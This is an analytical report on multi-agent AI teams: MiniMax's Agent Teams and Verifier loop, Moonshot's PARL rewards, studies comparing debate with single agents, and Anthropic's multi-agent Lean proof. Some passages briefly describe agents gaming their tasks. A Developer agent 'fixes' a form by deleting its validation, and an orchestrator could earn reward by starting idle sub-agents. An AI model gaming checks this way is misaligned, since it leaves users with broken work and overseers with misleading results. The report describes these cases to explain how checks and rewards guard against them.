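Schmid explains in *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* that freezing the sub-agents avoids the problem of assigning credit. If every agent were learning, a correct final answer could result from the orchestrator dividing the task well or from a sub-agent getting lucky. With frozen sub-agents, training changes only how the orchestrator delegates. Prompting Guide, a language-model tutorial site, adds that freezing makes training more stable.

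MiniMax would face both problems if it trained a whole team on one model. Each update would change every member at once, so a critic that had learned to catch the searcher's mistakes would soon be working with a searcher that made different ones. MiniMax may be able to manage this, but it hasn't explained how.

PARL's reward has three parts, according to Prompting Guide. The first rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents that work at the same time. Without it, the orchestrator tends to do tasks one after another, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. But the orchestrator could earn this reward by starting sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewards sub-agents for finishing their assigned work. The third rewards the quality of the final answer. The Decoder reported that the reward favours parallel work early in training, presumably so that the orchestrator tries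 it often enough to learn when it helps.

The rewards MiniMax describes for Forge include no counterpart to the first two parts. Forge relies on the speed term to encourage parallel work. MiniMax measures speed by elapsed time, while Moonshot counts "critical steps", the length of the longest chain of work.

Suppose three sub-agents take 4, 5 and 15 steps. The total is 24, but the stage counts as 15 critical steps because it isn't finished until the slowest sub-agent is done. If the orchestrator divides the same work into three parts of 8 steps, the total is still 24 but the critical count falls to 8. Adding a fourth sub-agent lowers the count only if it takes work from the slowest one. If a task has several stages, the critical count is the sum of the longest chain in each stage. Schmid points out that this encourages the orchestrator to balance the work rather than just start as many sub-agents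 as possible.

Counting steps keeps a slow website from making a good plan look bad. Clock time is closer to what users notice, and it includes the overhead of starting sub-agents.

Moonshot also compared its swarm with a single agent. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* gives K2.5's main result as a 4.5-fold reduction in latency, the time a user waits for an answer. For the later K2.6, Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes up to 300 sub-agents and workflows of up to 4,000 steps. In large-scale searches, the swarm needed 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps than a single agent and ran up to 4.5 times faster.

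These are the company's own figures for a type of task that suits parallel work unusually well. Even on this type of task, the time saved is far smaller than one might expect from the number of sub-agents, probably because some stages have to wait for others and each stage finishes only when its slowest sub-agent does.

*Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce* reported that Moonshot disclosed little about how it built Kimi K2.5 beyond a few details, including the rewards for starting sub-agents and solving problems correctly. But Moonshot did name the behaviour it wanted, the reward it used and the failures the reward was meant to prevent, which MiniMax has not done for Agent Teams.

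PARL also teaches something narrower than MiniMax claims for M2.7. It trains the orchestrator to divide work and collect results. The sub-agents' model stays frozen, so a "fact-checker" is only as sceptical as that model and its instructions make it. Moonshot's results therefore show that training can improve delegation, but not that it can teach agents to keep their roles or challenge each other.

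### Forge V2.0

MiniMax described a new version of Forge on 4 December 2026, the day after it released M4. In *Forge V2.0* (2026), MiniMax says that the first version settled whether it could train arbitrary white-box and black-box agents. The second was meant to do so at a much larger scale, with models of 3 trillion parameters, contexts of a million tokens and clusters of 10,000 chips. The stated aims do not include team training.

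Greater scale could still make team training more practical. A team produces several histories for each task, and an orchestrator with a longer context can take in more of its sub-agents' reports. MiniMax used 20% as much computation for reinforcement learning as for M4's pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. MiniMax also trained specialist models in 28 areas, then merged them, so a team running on M4 would still consist of copies of one model.

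MiniMax built Forge V2.0 for M4, which came out almost nine months after M2.7, so Forge V2.0 cannot explain how M2.7 learned to work in a team.

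## How MiniMax's team software divides and checks work

MiniMax has described the software that runs its agent teams in far more detail than the training behind them. In spring 2026 it added Agent Teams to its desktop app, MiniMax Agent, and renamed the app Mavis. The name is short for "MiniMax as a Jarvis", after the AI butler in the Iron Man films. M2.7 was among the models that came with it.

MiniMax probably launched Mavis agent mode in mid-May. KrASIA's *MiniMax launches Mavis agent mode* is dated 14 May. MiniMax's release notes (2026) give 1 May as the date of a rebuilt app in which several sub-agents could split up a task. A copy of MiniMax's announcement on a third-party blog is dated 27 April, which is probably wrong, since the announcement offers the finished app for download. MiniMax's own blog lists the announcement above an entry of 26 May, perhaps because the company added it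 late. The announcement treats M3 as a future model, so it must predate M3's release on 1 June.

MiniMax wrote that users complained most often that their agent wasn't replying. Someone who writes to an agent from a chat app expects an answer within seconds, even if the work takes an hour. An agent working alone might also stop after three of seven edits to ask whether to continue, or forget a requirement halfway through a long task, and it has to judge its own result.

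Only the last complaint clearly requires agents with different roles. A second agent that answers messages while the first one works would solve the silence, and a few lines of ordinary code can restart an agent that stops too early.

### One request, from message to article

In MiniMax's example, a user sends one message asking for a long article about agent teams, based on data from 2026, as both a plain-text file and a web page. The Leader, the agent that talks to the user, immediately replies that it has understood and will report back. It then turns the request into sub-tasks.

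MiniMax doesn't list the sub-tasks, but a sensible split would have five. Three Workers would research products, academic studies and costs, a fourth would write the article, and a fifth would produce the two files. The researchers could work in parallel, but the writer would have to wait for them. Each Worker can have its own tools, context and output requirements, so the researchers might have web search that the Worker producing the files lacks.

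When a researcher finishes, a Verifier checks the result. For research, MiniMax wants it to check that each source has a stable address, such as an official page or the author's own blog, and isn't out of date. The Verifier also looks for evidence against the claim. If a researcher cites a news aggregator for a launch date, the Verifier should send the work back with a request for the company's announcement.

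The Team Engine decides who runs next. It is an ordinary program, not an agent, and it keeps every sub-task in one of three states: producing, verifying or done. MiniMax calls the Worker and the Verifier adversaries, because each is trying to finish but one finishing makes the other start. For a single sub-task, the loop looks roughly like this:

```
attempts = 0
notes = none
state = producing

while state is not done:
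    result = Worker(brief, notes)
    attempts = attempts + 1

    state = verifying
    passed, notes = Verifier(brief, result)

    if passed:
        state = done
    else if attempts == 3:
        report to the Leader and stop
    else:
        state = producing
```

This is a reconstruction from MiniMax's description, and the limit of three is invented. MiniMax wrote that in coding tasks the Leader decides how many retries to allow. It also wrote that Ralph, an earlier loop of work and checking that partly inspired the design, must have a limit on repetitions.

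The limit matters more than one might expect. If every attempt has a 60% chance of passing, a sub-task needs 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 = 1.56 attempts on average. Each attempt takes one run of the Worker and one of the Verifier, so that is about 3.1 runs, where an unchecked Worker would need one. The chance of failing three times is 0.4³, or 6.4%. With five sub-tasks, the chance that at least one of them reaches the limit is 1 − 0.936⁵, about 28%. (This assumes that attempts are independent. The Verifier's notes should make later attempts better, but a Worker that misunderstood the brief once may well do so again.)

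While the agents work, the Team Engine keeps the Leader informed. The Leader can ask about a sub-task or send new instructions to a Worker or Verifier that is already running. If the user asks about progress, the Leader can answer, for example, that two of the five parts are finished and two more are with the Verifier. If the user has a new idea, the Leader can start another group of agents.

MiniMax contrasts this with the usual way of calling a sub-agent, where the main agent sends one prompt and gets back one block of text. KDnuggets' *Does MiniMax Agent Actually Make Work Easier?* found the design more defensible than letting a few agents chat. It also noted that the general structure isn't new, since Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, already had a lead agent that assigns work to separate teammates.

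### How the agents pass information

Each agent has its own context, so the researchers' dead ends don't fill up the writer's context. But the writer also has none of the research until another agent passes it on. MiniMax provides four ways to do this.

Agents share material mainly through handoff files. For example, a researcher that has read dozens of web pages saves a digest for the writer, then sends the writer the file's location and a short summary. Material that several agents need, such as an agreed list of product names and dates, goes on a shared whiteboard, a file that any agent can consult at any time.

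Neither of these interrupts an agent while it works. If the writer is recommending a product and a researcher discovers that it has shut down, the writer may not see a note on the whiteboard in time. An agent can therefore send a direct message to another agent that is still running.

The fourth way is memory. An agent that finds that a site blocks automated readers can record this, and the software passes the hint to later runs of the same agent and to any run in progress. A false lesson would presumably spread just as easily. MiniMax wrote that rules about what agents may save can't depend on the agents' self-discipline. On 20 May it began to require a reason for anything an agent saves about the user, to keep details of one project out of the user's personal memory.

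MiniMax doesn't show everything to every agent because each Worker would have to process every shared passage again at every step. If a 2,000-token note is in the contexts of five Workers that each run for 30 steps, they process 5 × 30 × 2,000 = 300,000 tokens. If the note is on the whiteboard instead and two Workers open it with ten steps left, they process 2 × 10 × 2,000 = 40,000. (Storing earlier computations reduces the work in both cases.) But the whiteboard only helps if the right two Workers open the note, and an agent that doesn't know it is missing something has little reason to look.

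Agents and the Team Engine can give an agent instructions, start it or stop it, just as a user of the app can. MiniMax called this equal rights for agents and humans, but added that agents don't get unlimited permissions and that humans stay responsible. One practical benefit is that actions by users, agents and the Team Engine can all go into the same record.

### Programming teams and human approval

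For programming, MiniMax describes a Leader, a Developer, a Tester and a Reviewer. The Developer is a Worker, and the Tester and Reviewer share the job a Verifier would otherwise do.

In a hypothetical example, a sign-up form wrongly rejects email addresses with a plus sign. The Leader gives the Developer a brief with the requirement, the relevant files and a list of things to avoid. The Developer fixes the problem by deleting the address check. The Tester runs the existing tests and tries an address with a plus sign, and everything passes. The Reviewer then reads the change and objects that the form now accepts "hello" as an address.

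The Tester determines whether the code passes known checks, and its evidence must come from a command or a test. The Reviewer judges whether the change should be made at all, looking for things like new security permissions, passwords in log files and edits to files outside the task. MiniMax suggests that several Reviewers could work in parallel, with one checking only security.

When a test fails, the Leader has to find out why. The Developer may need to fix the code, or the Tester may need to collect more detailed logs. If the fault is in the computer setup, sending the code back to the Developer won't help. This makes the Leader more important than in the simple loop, which sends all failed work back to the agent that produced it.

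MiniMax wrote that a human must approve high-risk actions, such as merging code into the main version or overwriting live data. The Leader should also come back to the user when work is blocked or needs a decision.

The app also does some of what the blog post describes. From 16 May, it sorted commands into ones it would allow, ask about or block, and required the user's explicit consent to catastrophic ones. Three days later, MiniMax added a list of high-risk commands that the app blocks immediately, and had a language model review medium-risk ones. In July, MiniMax gave agents control of a built-in browser, which asks for confirmation before an agent publishes, sends or submits anything.

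This kind of block is much stronger than an objection from another agent, such as the message that failed to stop the malicious package in Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs. But MiniMax's app had a mode called "Always Authorize", and MiniMax doesn't say whether merging code counts as catastrophic. A user who chose that mode may have given up some of the approvals that MiniMax calls essential in its post.

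### What a team costs

MiniMax acknowledges that agent teams add overhead in handing over information, sharing it, and aggregating several results into one. Ten agents can easily collect ten sets of notes at once, but it is hard to turn those notes into one article with consistent facts, matching citations and a single style. MiniMax wants the Leader to do this work itself, since calling in more Workers to fill the gaps usually makes things worse. It also wrote that a larger context window wouldn't remove any of this overhead.

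Checking is expensive too, especially when it is careful. MiniMax warned that a Verifier that only checks superficially gives users a false sense of safety. The Team Engine may make this failure hard to notice, because every sub-task reaches "done" on the first attempt if the Verifier approves everything. A Worker can also keep making small changes that the Verifier keeps rejecting, which makes the job more expensive without improving the result.

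Users also wait longer. Moonshot's swarm saved time on large-scale searches, which are easy to divide, but the article's stages must be done in order.

With invented times, one agent might spend 4 minutes on each of the three research topics, 10 on writing and 3 on producing the files, for a total of 25 minutes. The team researches all three topics at once in 4 minutes, then takes 3 minutes to check the research, 10 to write, 4 to check the draft, 3 to produce the files and 2 to check them, for a total of 26 minutes. Working in parallel saves 8 minutes, but the checks add 9. If the Verifier rejects the first draft and the second takes as long to write and check, the team needs 40 minutes.

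BestHub's *How a Multi‑Agent Team Built an HTML Page in One Take* describes a trial of Mavis in which the team built an interactive web page from a single prompt in 28 minutes. The trial is good evidence that the team could finish a job without reminders to continue, but it doesn't show whether one agent would have been slower or done worse.

Given these drawbacks, MiniMax recommends a single agent, or ordinary automation, for short, predictable, low-risk tasks, such as correcting a typo or changing one value in a program. A team becomes more worthwhile as tasks get longer and riskier, involve more interdependent steps, and produce lessons the agents can reuse. By this standard, one agent should probably plan the classmates' dinner. MiniMax also cites the paper *Cost of Consensus*, in which debating agents used more tokens than self-correcting agents but were no more accurate.

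MiniMax makes a weaker argument for teams when it says that users should count the agents' growing experience as part of the benefit of using extra tokens. It also recommends giving single agents memory and skills, so they would gain experience too. The argument favours teams only if a team learns more per token than a single agent, and MiniMax gives no reason to think that it does.

MiniMax wrote that it shouldn't encourage people to start a team for everything, but a version of its app from early summer used a team by default. Users could switch to a single agent, and the release notes describe the setting as "default team, opt-in single". The Leader may still have handled small tasks alone, since MiniMax expects it to judge first whether a task justifies a team.

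### What the software does and what the model does

MiniMax's post describes a multi-agent system as "a runtime, not prompt orchestration". A runtime is software that stays active while other programs work and controls what they can do. MiniMax wrote that using a few prompts to have a model play different roles had been "only the initial demo", and that most of the work went into the software around the model. A second English version of the post is slightly milder and calls prompt design one part of the system.

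In March, MiniMax responded to the limits of prompting by building teamwork abilities into the model. In the May post, it instead relies on the Team Engine, separate tools and contexts, and firm limits on what agents can do. The post mentions M2.7 only in a list of what a subscription covers, and doesn't describe it as specially trained for teamwork.

Two other remarks suggest that MiniMax didn't want to rely on the model. In a comparison with other products, it said that the stability of Claude Code's teams depends on the model because the lead agent assigns work by its own judgement, and it listed this as a weakness. It also wrote that a lighter Team Engine, with AI in charge of scheduling, would have to wait for stronger models. M2.7 was its newest model at the time, and if it had been able to run a team reliably by itself, MiniMax would have had much less reason to build the engine.

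Still, both positions can be partly right, because the software and the model handle different parts of the work. The Team Engine can guarantee that every result goes to a Verifier, but it can't make the Verifier find mistakes. In programming, the software can do quite a lot of the checking, because a program can detect a failed test. In research, it could check that the Verifier opened each source, but the model has to judge whether the source supports the claim. The Leader's work of dividing the request and merging the results depends almost entirely on the model.

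The software can therefore largely provide two of the four abilities that MiniMax listed in March. An agent can't easily do another's job without the tools for it, and it can't skip a check that the engine starts automatically. Separate tools, contexts and memories should also make the agents behave somewhat differently from one another. Finding fault with a teammate's work still depends mostly on the model. If M2.7 did have special training for teamwork, it would probably help most with this.

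The best available measurement concerns single agents. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran M2.5 and another model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, on 50 programming tasks in three different harnesses. The choice of harness changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40. For a given model, the share of tasks solved differed by at most 8 percentage points, or four tasks out of 50. If the same were true of teams, the software would affect the number of tokens a job uses much more than its chance of success. But a harness that makes a second agent check every result probably differs more from a single-agent harness than those three differ from one another, so its effect on success could be larger.

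The contributions are also hard to separate because MiniMax trained its models in some of the same software. OpenCode, one of the harnesses that Vats and Golev tested, was also one of those MiniMax used for reinforcement learning, and early versions of the desktop app included a copy of it. M2.7 may have worked well in the app partly because it had been trained in OpenCode, which would be different from having a general ability to work in teams.

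MiniMax could measure much of this. In September it published a note on a test system for comparing versions of its harness. The company could give the same requests to the team with the Verifier switched off, and then with M2.5 in place of M2.7. Since July, users have been able to connect other companies' models to the app, so outsiders could run similar tests if those models work in a team. The May post contains no measurements of how well MiniMax's own teams performed.

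### From Mavis to MiniMax Code

On 29 May, about two weeks after KrASIA's notice, MiniMax changed the app's name from Mavis to MiniMax Code. Early in June it added a panel showing the details of each sub-task and a feature that automatically restarts stuck sub-tasks. On 13 July it released a version with an entirely rebuilt core.

Agent Teams remained available after the rebuild, and MiniMax still recommends it for complex work in documentation that covers features added in July. MiniMax sensibly advises users to give the team a clear goal, constraints and acceptance criteria (the conditions the result has to meet), since a Verifier can't do much with a vague request. The release notes from the July rebuild to the end of September don't mention Agent Teams by name, but they mention Goal mode several times. Goal mode keeps the app working towards an objective until it succeeds or can't continue.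 It deals with agents that stop too early, a problem that had been one of MiniMax's original arguments for using a team.

In the May post, MiniMax wrote that it would soon open-source its latest MiniMax Agent, probably together with M3. M3 came out on 1 June without it, and MiniMax later open-sourced less than it had promised. MiniMax had a public code repository named after the app, but at one stage used it only to collect bug reports.

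On 18 September, three and a half months after M3, MiniMax published the source code of MiniMax Code CLI, a terminal version of MiniMax Code, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. *MiniMax Code CLI 正式开源，在评测中取得 76.7% 的任务通过率* (杨, 2026) reports that the CLI is a core component of the desktop app and passed 76.7% of the tasks in an evaluation of coding harnesses. TechNode's *MiniMax open-sources MiniMax Code terminal coding agent* (2026) describes it as a coding agent that can understand a project, change its files and run tests.

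Neither description mentions a Leader, a Verifier or the Team Engine. But MiniMax's summary of its notes on the published code lists "sub-task delivery", so the code probably includes some way of handing work to other agents. That may not be the whole team system, so the release doesn't show that MiniMax has fully kept its promise.

Teamwork also became less prominent in MiniMax's model announcements. The company presented M3 as combining strong coding and agent skills, a context of up to a million tokens, and the ability to read images and video. The long context may slightly weaken the case for teams. At a million tokens, M3 needs a twentieth of the computation per token that the previous generation did, which makes it more practical for one agent to keep a long history, though that agent would still be checking its own work. MiniMax also said it simulated human users when training M3,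 so that the model would get used to people who change their minds and add requirements.

In December, MiniMax listed the areas where it considers M4 the strongest Chinese or open model. The list includes coding, chip design, finance and computer use, but not teamwork between agents.

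## Whether a team of agents does better than one

In its May post, MiniMax wrote that an agent working alone is "both the judge and the contestant", because it has to assess its own result. That is a good reason to try a second agent, but it doesn't show that the second agent is worth the extra tokens it uses. A single agent could use the same number of tokens to think for longer, or to answer the question ten times and keep the most common answer.

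### What counts as a fair comparison

Researchers often compare a team with one agent that gets a single try. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies to see how teams do against a stronger opponent. Teams had beaten a single try in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the single agent could answer several times and combine its answers. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than single agents that could do this or had the same budget as the team, though one study favoured teams.

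Many of these teams used debate, in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyses experiments by Choi and colleagues, who ran debates on 14 combinations of a model and a test. One agent answering once was right 67.0% of the time. When five agents answered separately, a majority vote on their answers was right 74.7% of the time. Two rounds of debate then lowered the five agents' accuracy to 71.5%, which was 4.5 points better than one agent but about 3 points worse than the vote.

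The vote was also much cheaper than the debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for how many separate answers one agent could write with the tokens of a debate:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

K is the number of agents and T is the number of rounds. The first term counts the answers the agents write, and the second counts the answers they read from each other. r is the answer's share of the total tokens in one prompt and its answer. With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the prompt (r = 0.5), k is 10 + 10 = 20, so a fair comparison for this debate is one agent that answers 20 times. With ten agents, k rises to 65 because each agent reads answers from nine others.

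Communication can add information only if the agents start with different evidence. Suppose three agents each see a different coin, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. One or two of them can only guess, but all three can always work out the answer by sharing what they saw. If every agent sees all three coins, their messages add nothing that one careful agent couldn't work out alone.

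For a team to do better than one agent, its members need different evidence, but that is not enough, because they still have to share and combine it. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence among debating agents, they scored worse than random guessing among the four answers.

### Debates between copies of one model

The paper that MiniMax cites as a warning about teams, *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), is a study of debate among ten copies of a small model. The copies worked for three rounds on arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers and on university-level questions in subjects such as physics, formal logic and accounting. In the second and third rounds of a debate, each copy read the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In the control condition, each of ten copies revised its answer after reading only its own previous attempt. Both groups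 chose the final answer by vote.

Debate never did clearly better than having copies of the model work separately. With Qwen2.5-7B, the debaters got 58.8% of the arithmetic problems right, and the separate copies got 61.0%. On the university questions, the debaters got 60.7% and the separate copies 66.7%. With Ministral-3-8B, the debaters got only 20.7% of the arithmetic problems right, compared with 48.3% for the separate copies. The differences for a third model, Llama-3.1-8B, were not statistically significant.

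Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as working separately, mostly for reading. On the arithmetic problems, the Qwen copies wrote about 2,400 tokens per problem either way, but read 15,800 when debating and 3,100 when working separately.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also had agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. Qwen scored 63.2% on arithmetic this way, higher than when it read other agents' reasoning about the problem it was solving. The researchers point out that the unrelated reasoning may have contained useful arithmetic, but the result still counts against the idea that the content of the discussion is what helps.

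A second formula from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi helps to explain these results. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right, the share changes by

(1 − p)a − pb

This is negative when p is above a / (a + b). For Ministral on arithmetic, Bertalanič and Fortuna measured a = 10.7% and b = 70.0%, so discussion lowers accuracy once more than about 13% of the agents are right. The model got 24.7% right in a single try, so it had more to lose than to gain. For Qwen on the same problems, a was 18.8% and b was 6.9%, which puts the limit at about 73%, far above its 25.6% in a single try. Discussion therefore helped Qwen, but working separately helped it slightly more. (The formula treats both probabilities as constant, which is a simplification.)

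Since both groups had ten agents, the experiment mainly tests whether talking helps and is weaker evidence about team size. Bertalanič and Fortuna also ran one comparison with a single agent, which got ten times the usual output budget to check its own work. It matched or beat the debaters with a fraction of their total tokens. On the university questions, Qwen scored 6 points higher this way.

The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and no roles or tools, so the results may not carry over to a structured team running on M2.7. MiniMax cites the paper fairly, noting that the finding concerns specific models and debates among identical agents. It concludes that teams need structure and stopping rules.

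Other experiments from 2026 had similar results. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. On questions that require several linked facts, single agents matched or beat teams in three model families, including Gemini 2.5. Prompts didn't count toward the token limit, so agents in a team could read each other's messages without using up their thinking tokens, but the teams still did no better. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and held the number of tokens that agents wrote equal. Debate was equally or less accurate, took about 1.6 times as long and used 2.3 to 4.1 times as many tokens in total.

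The evidence against debate is therefore fairly strong, at least for questions that one agent can read in full and answer without tools. Most of the work that MiniMax recommends for teams instead involves long searches, many files and several separate results.

### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on tasks that require tools. In "independent" teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results. "Centralized" teams had a lead agent, "decentralized" teams had agents that talked to each other directly, and "hybrid" teams had both. They tested 260 combinations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks.

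Across all of them, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but the results varied greatly between tasks. The table shows the average success rates Kim and colleagues reported for the single agent and the best kind of team on each task.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% |
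| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% |

The table makes teams look better than they are because it shows only the best of four designs, picked after the results were known. The worst design for planning, the independent team, succeeded only 17.0% of the time. Some of the differences are also too small to mean much. For software repair, eight models attempted 20 tasks each, so a drop from 52.2% to 51.1% is about two tasks out of 160.

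The gap between finance and planning is much too large to be chance, and the run records help explain it. In the finance tasks, one agent could read company filings while another read the news and a third looked at operations. A lead agent then combined their findings. A single agent tended to search these sources one after another and cover each thinly.

One planning task was to make a wall in the game Minecraft. A single agent did this in three steps: looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and crafting the wall. The team had one agent handle the recipe, a second check which blocks were available and a third do the crafting. The second agent's report was useless because every agent could already see the blocks. The task was too small to divide, and the team spent its effort on messages about it.

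Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The table fits this only loosely. The best team beat the single agent on all three tasks where the single agent was below that level, though barely on command-line work. It also did slightly better on office tasks, where the single agent was well above that level. Whether the work can be divided seems to matter more than the single agent's success rate.

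Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of working rounds, but they estimate that the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. Some of the teams' gain in finance may therefore come from extra computation. Their losses in planning are more convincing, because the teams did worse despite using more tokens.

The models in that study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison in October with eight newer models, including MiniMax's M3. Each model did 166 office and research tasks twice in the same basic harness, once alone and once as a main agent that could start sub-agents. One task was to survey research papers and prepare a presentation, and the researchers' ideal plan for it used nine sub-agents in three waves. They judged that 77 of the 166 tasks needed no sub-agents.

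For most of the open models, sub-agents raised the success rate and shortened the longest chain of steps, but also raised the cost. Only Kimi K3 improved on all three measures. The two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, cost more and did worse with sub-agents. Sub-agents helped when they worked on separate parts at the same time or kept long search results out of the main agent's context. They hurt when the main agent delegated work it could have done itself or accepted a result without checking it.

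Ding and colleagues limited every agent to a context of 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of what M3 can read. A single M3 agent with its full context would have had less need to delegate reading to sub-agents. The sub-agents reported only to the main agent, so the experiment measures delegation and doesn't test whether agents can argue with each other productively.

### No independent team test of M2.7

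A search of research papers found no independent test of M2.7 in a team, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest evidence it found is Ding and colleagues' test of M3, a later model. M2.7's single-agent scores don't show how well it would do in a team, because a model that works well alone may not delegate well. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, is a strong model but did worse with sub-agents.

A useful test would compare M2.7 working alone and in a team on the same long tasks, with the same tools and total number of tokens. Outside researchers could run this test with the public weights.

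### Independent checking and the number of agents

The Verifier, which can send work back, looks like the most promising part of MiniMax's design, and neither debate nor delegation includes it. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what it could add.

Suppose a Worker is right 60% of the time. The Verifier rejects 70% of wrong answers and, by mistake, 10% of right ones. The Worker gets one fresh try at each rejected answer, and the team accepts the second answer without checking it. For 100 tasks, this gives:

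- The Worker produces 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones.
- The Verifier accepts 54 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones.
- It rejects the other 34, and the second try gets 60% of those right, which is 20.4.
- The team ends up with 54 + 20.4 = 74.4 right answers.

If the Verifier tends to miss the same mistakes as the Worker and rejects only 20% of wrong answers, it still rejects 6 right answers but only 8 wrong ones. The Worker then retries 14 tasks and gets 8.4 of them right, which brings the total to 62.4. Five-sixths of the team's benefit is gone, even though the agents and their roles are the same.

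The gain in accuracy from this kind of checking is

gain = p(1 − p)(d − f)

Here p is the Worker's accuracy, d is the share of wrong answers the Verifier rejects, and f is the share of right answers it rejects. The good Verifier adds 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.144, or 14.4 points, and the one with shared blind spots adds 2.4 points. A Verifier that rejects everything adds nothing, because d and f are then equal. If the Worker is right 95% of the time, even the good Verifier adds less than 3 points, which may partly explain why Kim and colleagues saw less benefit where single agents already did well.

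Extra Workers are a poor substitute. Suppose the questions have only two possible answers and several Workers vote, each making its own independent mistakes. Three Workers reach 64.8%, nine reach 73.3%, and it takes eleven to overtake the single Worker with the good Verifier, which needs only 2.34 runs per task on average. If all the Workers make the same mistakes, a thousand of them will still be right 60% of the time. Real copies of a model fall somewhere between these extremes. (Voting works better when there are many possible wrong answers, since the wrong votes are then more likely to split.)

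The calculation again treats the second try as independent of the first, which flatters the Verifier.

The experiments offer some evidence that checking is the bottleneck. In Ministral's arithmetic debates, at least one of the ten agents had the right answer for 53.0% of the problems, but the team chose it for only 20.7%. A good judge could have more than doubled the score from the same ten agents. Kim and colleagues report that errors caused 17.2 times as much extra work in independent teams as with a single agent, and 4.4 times as much in teams with a leader that checked results. The extra-work comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because that measure did not help predict success once they accounted for other features of the teams.

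If the Worker and the Verifier share blind spots because they run on the same model, one remedy is to run them on different models. *HCP-MAD* (2026) found that adding debaters improved accuracy only slightly but took much more computation, and it proposes a debate between two agents running on different models. The debate stops if they agree, keep swapping answers or stay deadlocked.

A better remedy is evidence that doesn't come from a language model, such as the test results MiniMax requires from its Tester.

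### A thousand agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

In the most impressive work by agent teams so far, the agents had an unusually reliable way to check their work. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents wrote out Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. They finished in 11 days, with occasional direction from one researcher, after writing about 6 billion tokens and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

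*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run, in which a lead agent and 999 helpers produced a proof one-seventh as long as the first run's. They took 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens. But they ran on a newer model, and Anthropic gave them the final theorem and 59 milestones to prove, the definitions they needed, and 47 smaller results already proved in the first run. The lower token count is therefore not evidence that a thousand agents are more efficient than dozens.

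Anthropic doesn't report any attempt at the whole proof by one agent working alone. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University research group behind the software that coordinated the first run, wrote that a proof of this size is too large for any single agent. The working time alone makes this plausible. If all 1,000 agents in the second run worked throughout, they put in 28,700 hours, and one agent at the same pace would need more than three years. The team's main advantage was speed, which a comparison with equal token budgets would not measure.

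This job suited a team partly because it was much easier to divide than an article. Once the agents had agreed on the exact wording of a theorem, one could prove it while another used it in a later proof.

Lean also made checking easy and almost perfectly reliable. In the terms of the Worker and Verifier example, d is close to 1 and f is close to 0, and an agent can try any number of times. A thousand agents can also build on each other's results without having to trust them.

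But agents can't use Lean to find out whether a theorem they have set out to prove is true, so they could waste days on a false one. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked each statement before work on it began, which caught several false statements early. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's argument. The second agent redid the calculation, agreed and dropped its approach. MiniMax wants agents to challenge their teammates in this way. The example shows that current models can do so, although Anthropic published selected excerpts and no success rate.

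Finally, the team needed a shared record of the work. In the first run, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what others had done. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, DAPLab's software, which keeps a map of the theorems and shows which ones are ready to prove. The thousand agents in the second run used an ordinary database to claim tasks and share notes. Sharing one machine also caused problems, and more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

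These records and roles also kept the agents' interactions simple. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with defined requests and results, but have more trouble as equals with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

Software can offer similar conditions when it comes with good tests. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, reports an experiment in which Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had agents rebuild the database program SQLite using only its documentation. Planner agents divided the work, Worker agents wrote the code, and Cursor then ran tests the agents hadn't seen. With the model Grok 4.5, Cursor's new team software passed 80% of the tests after four hours. With the same model, the older software got so out of control that Cursor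 paused it before the second hour.

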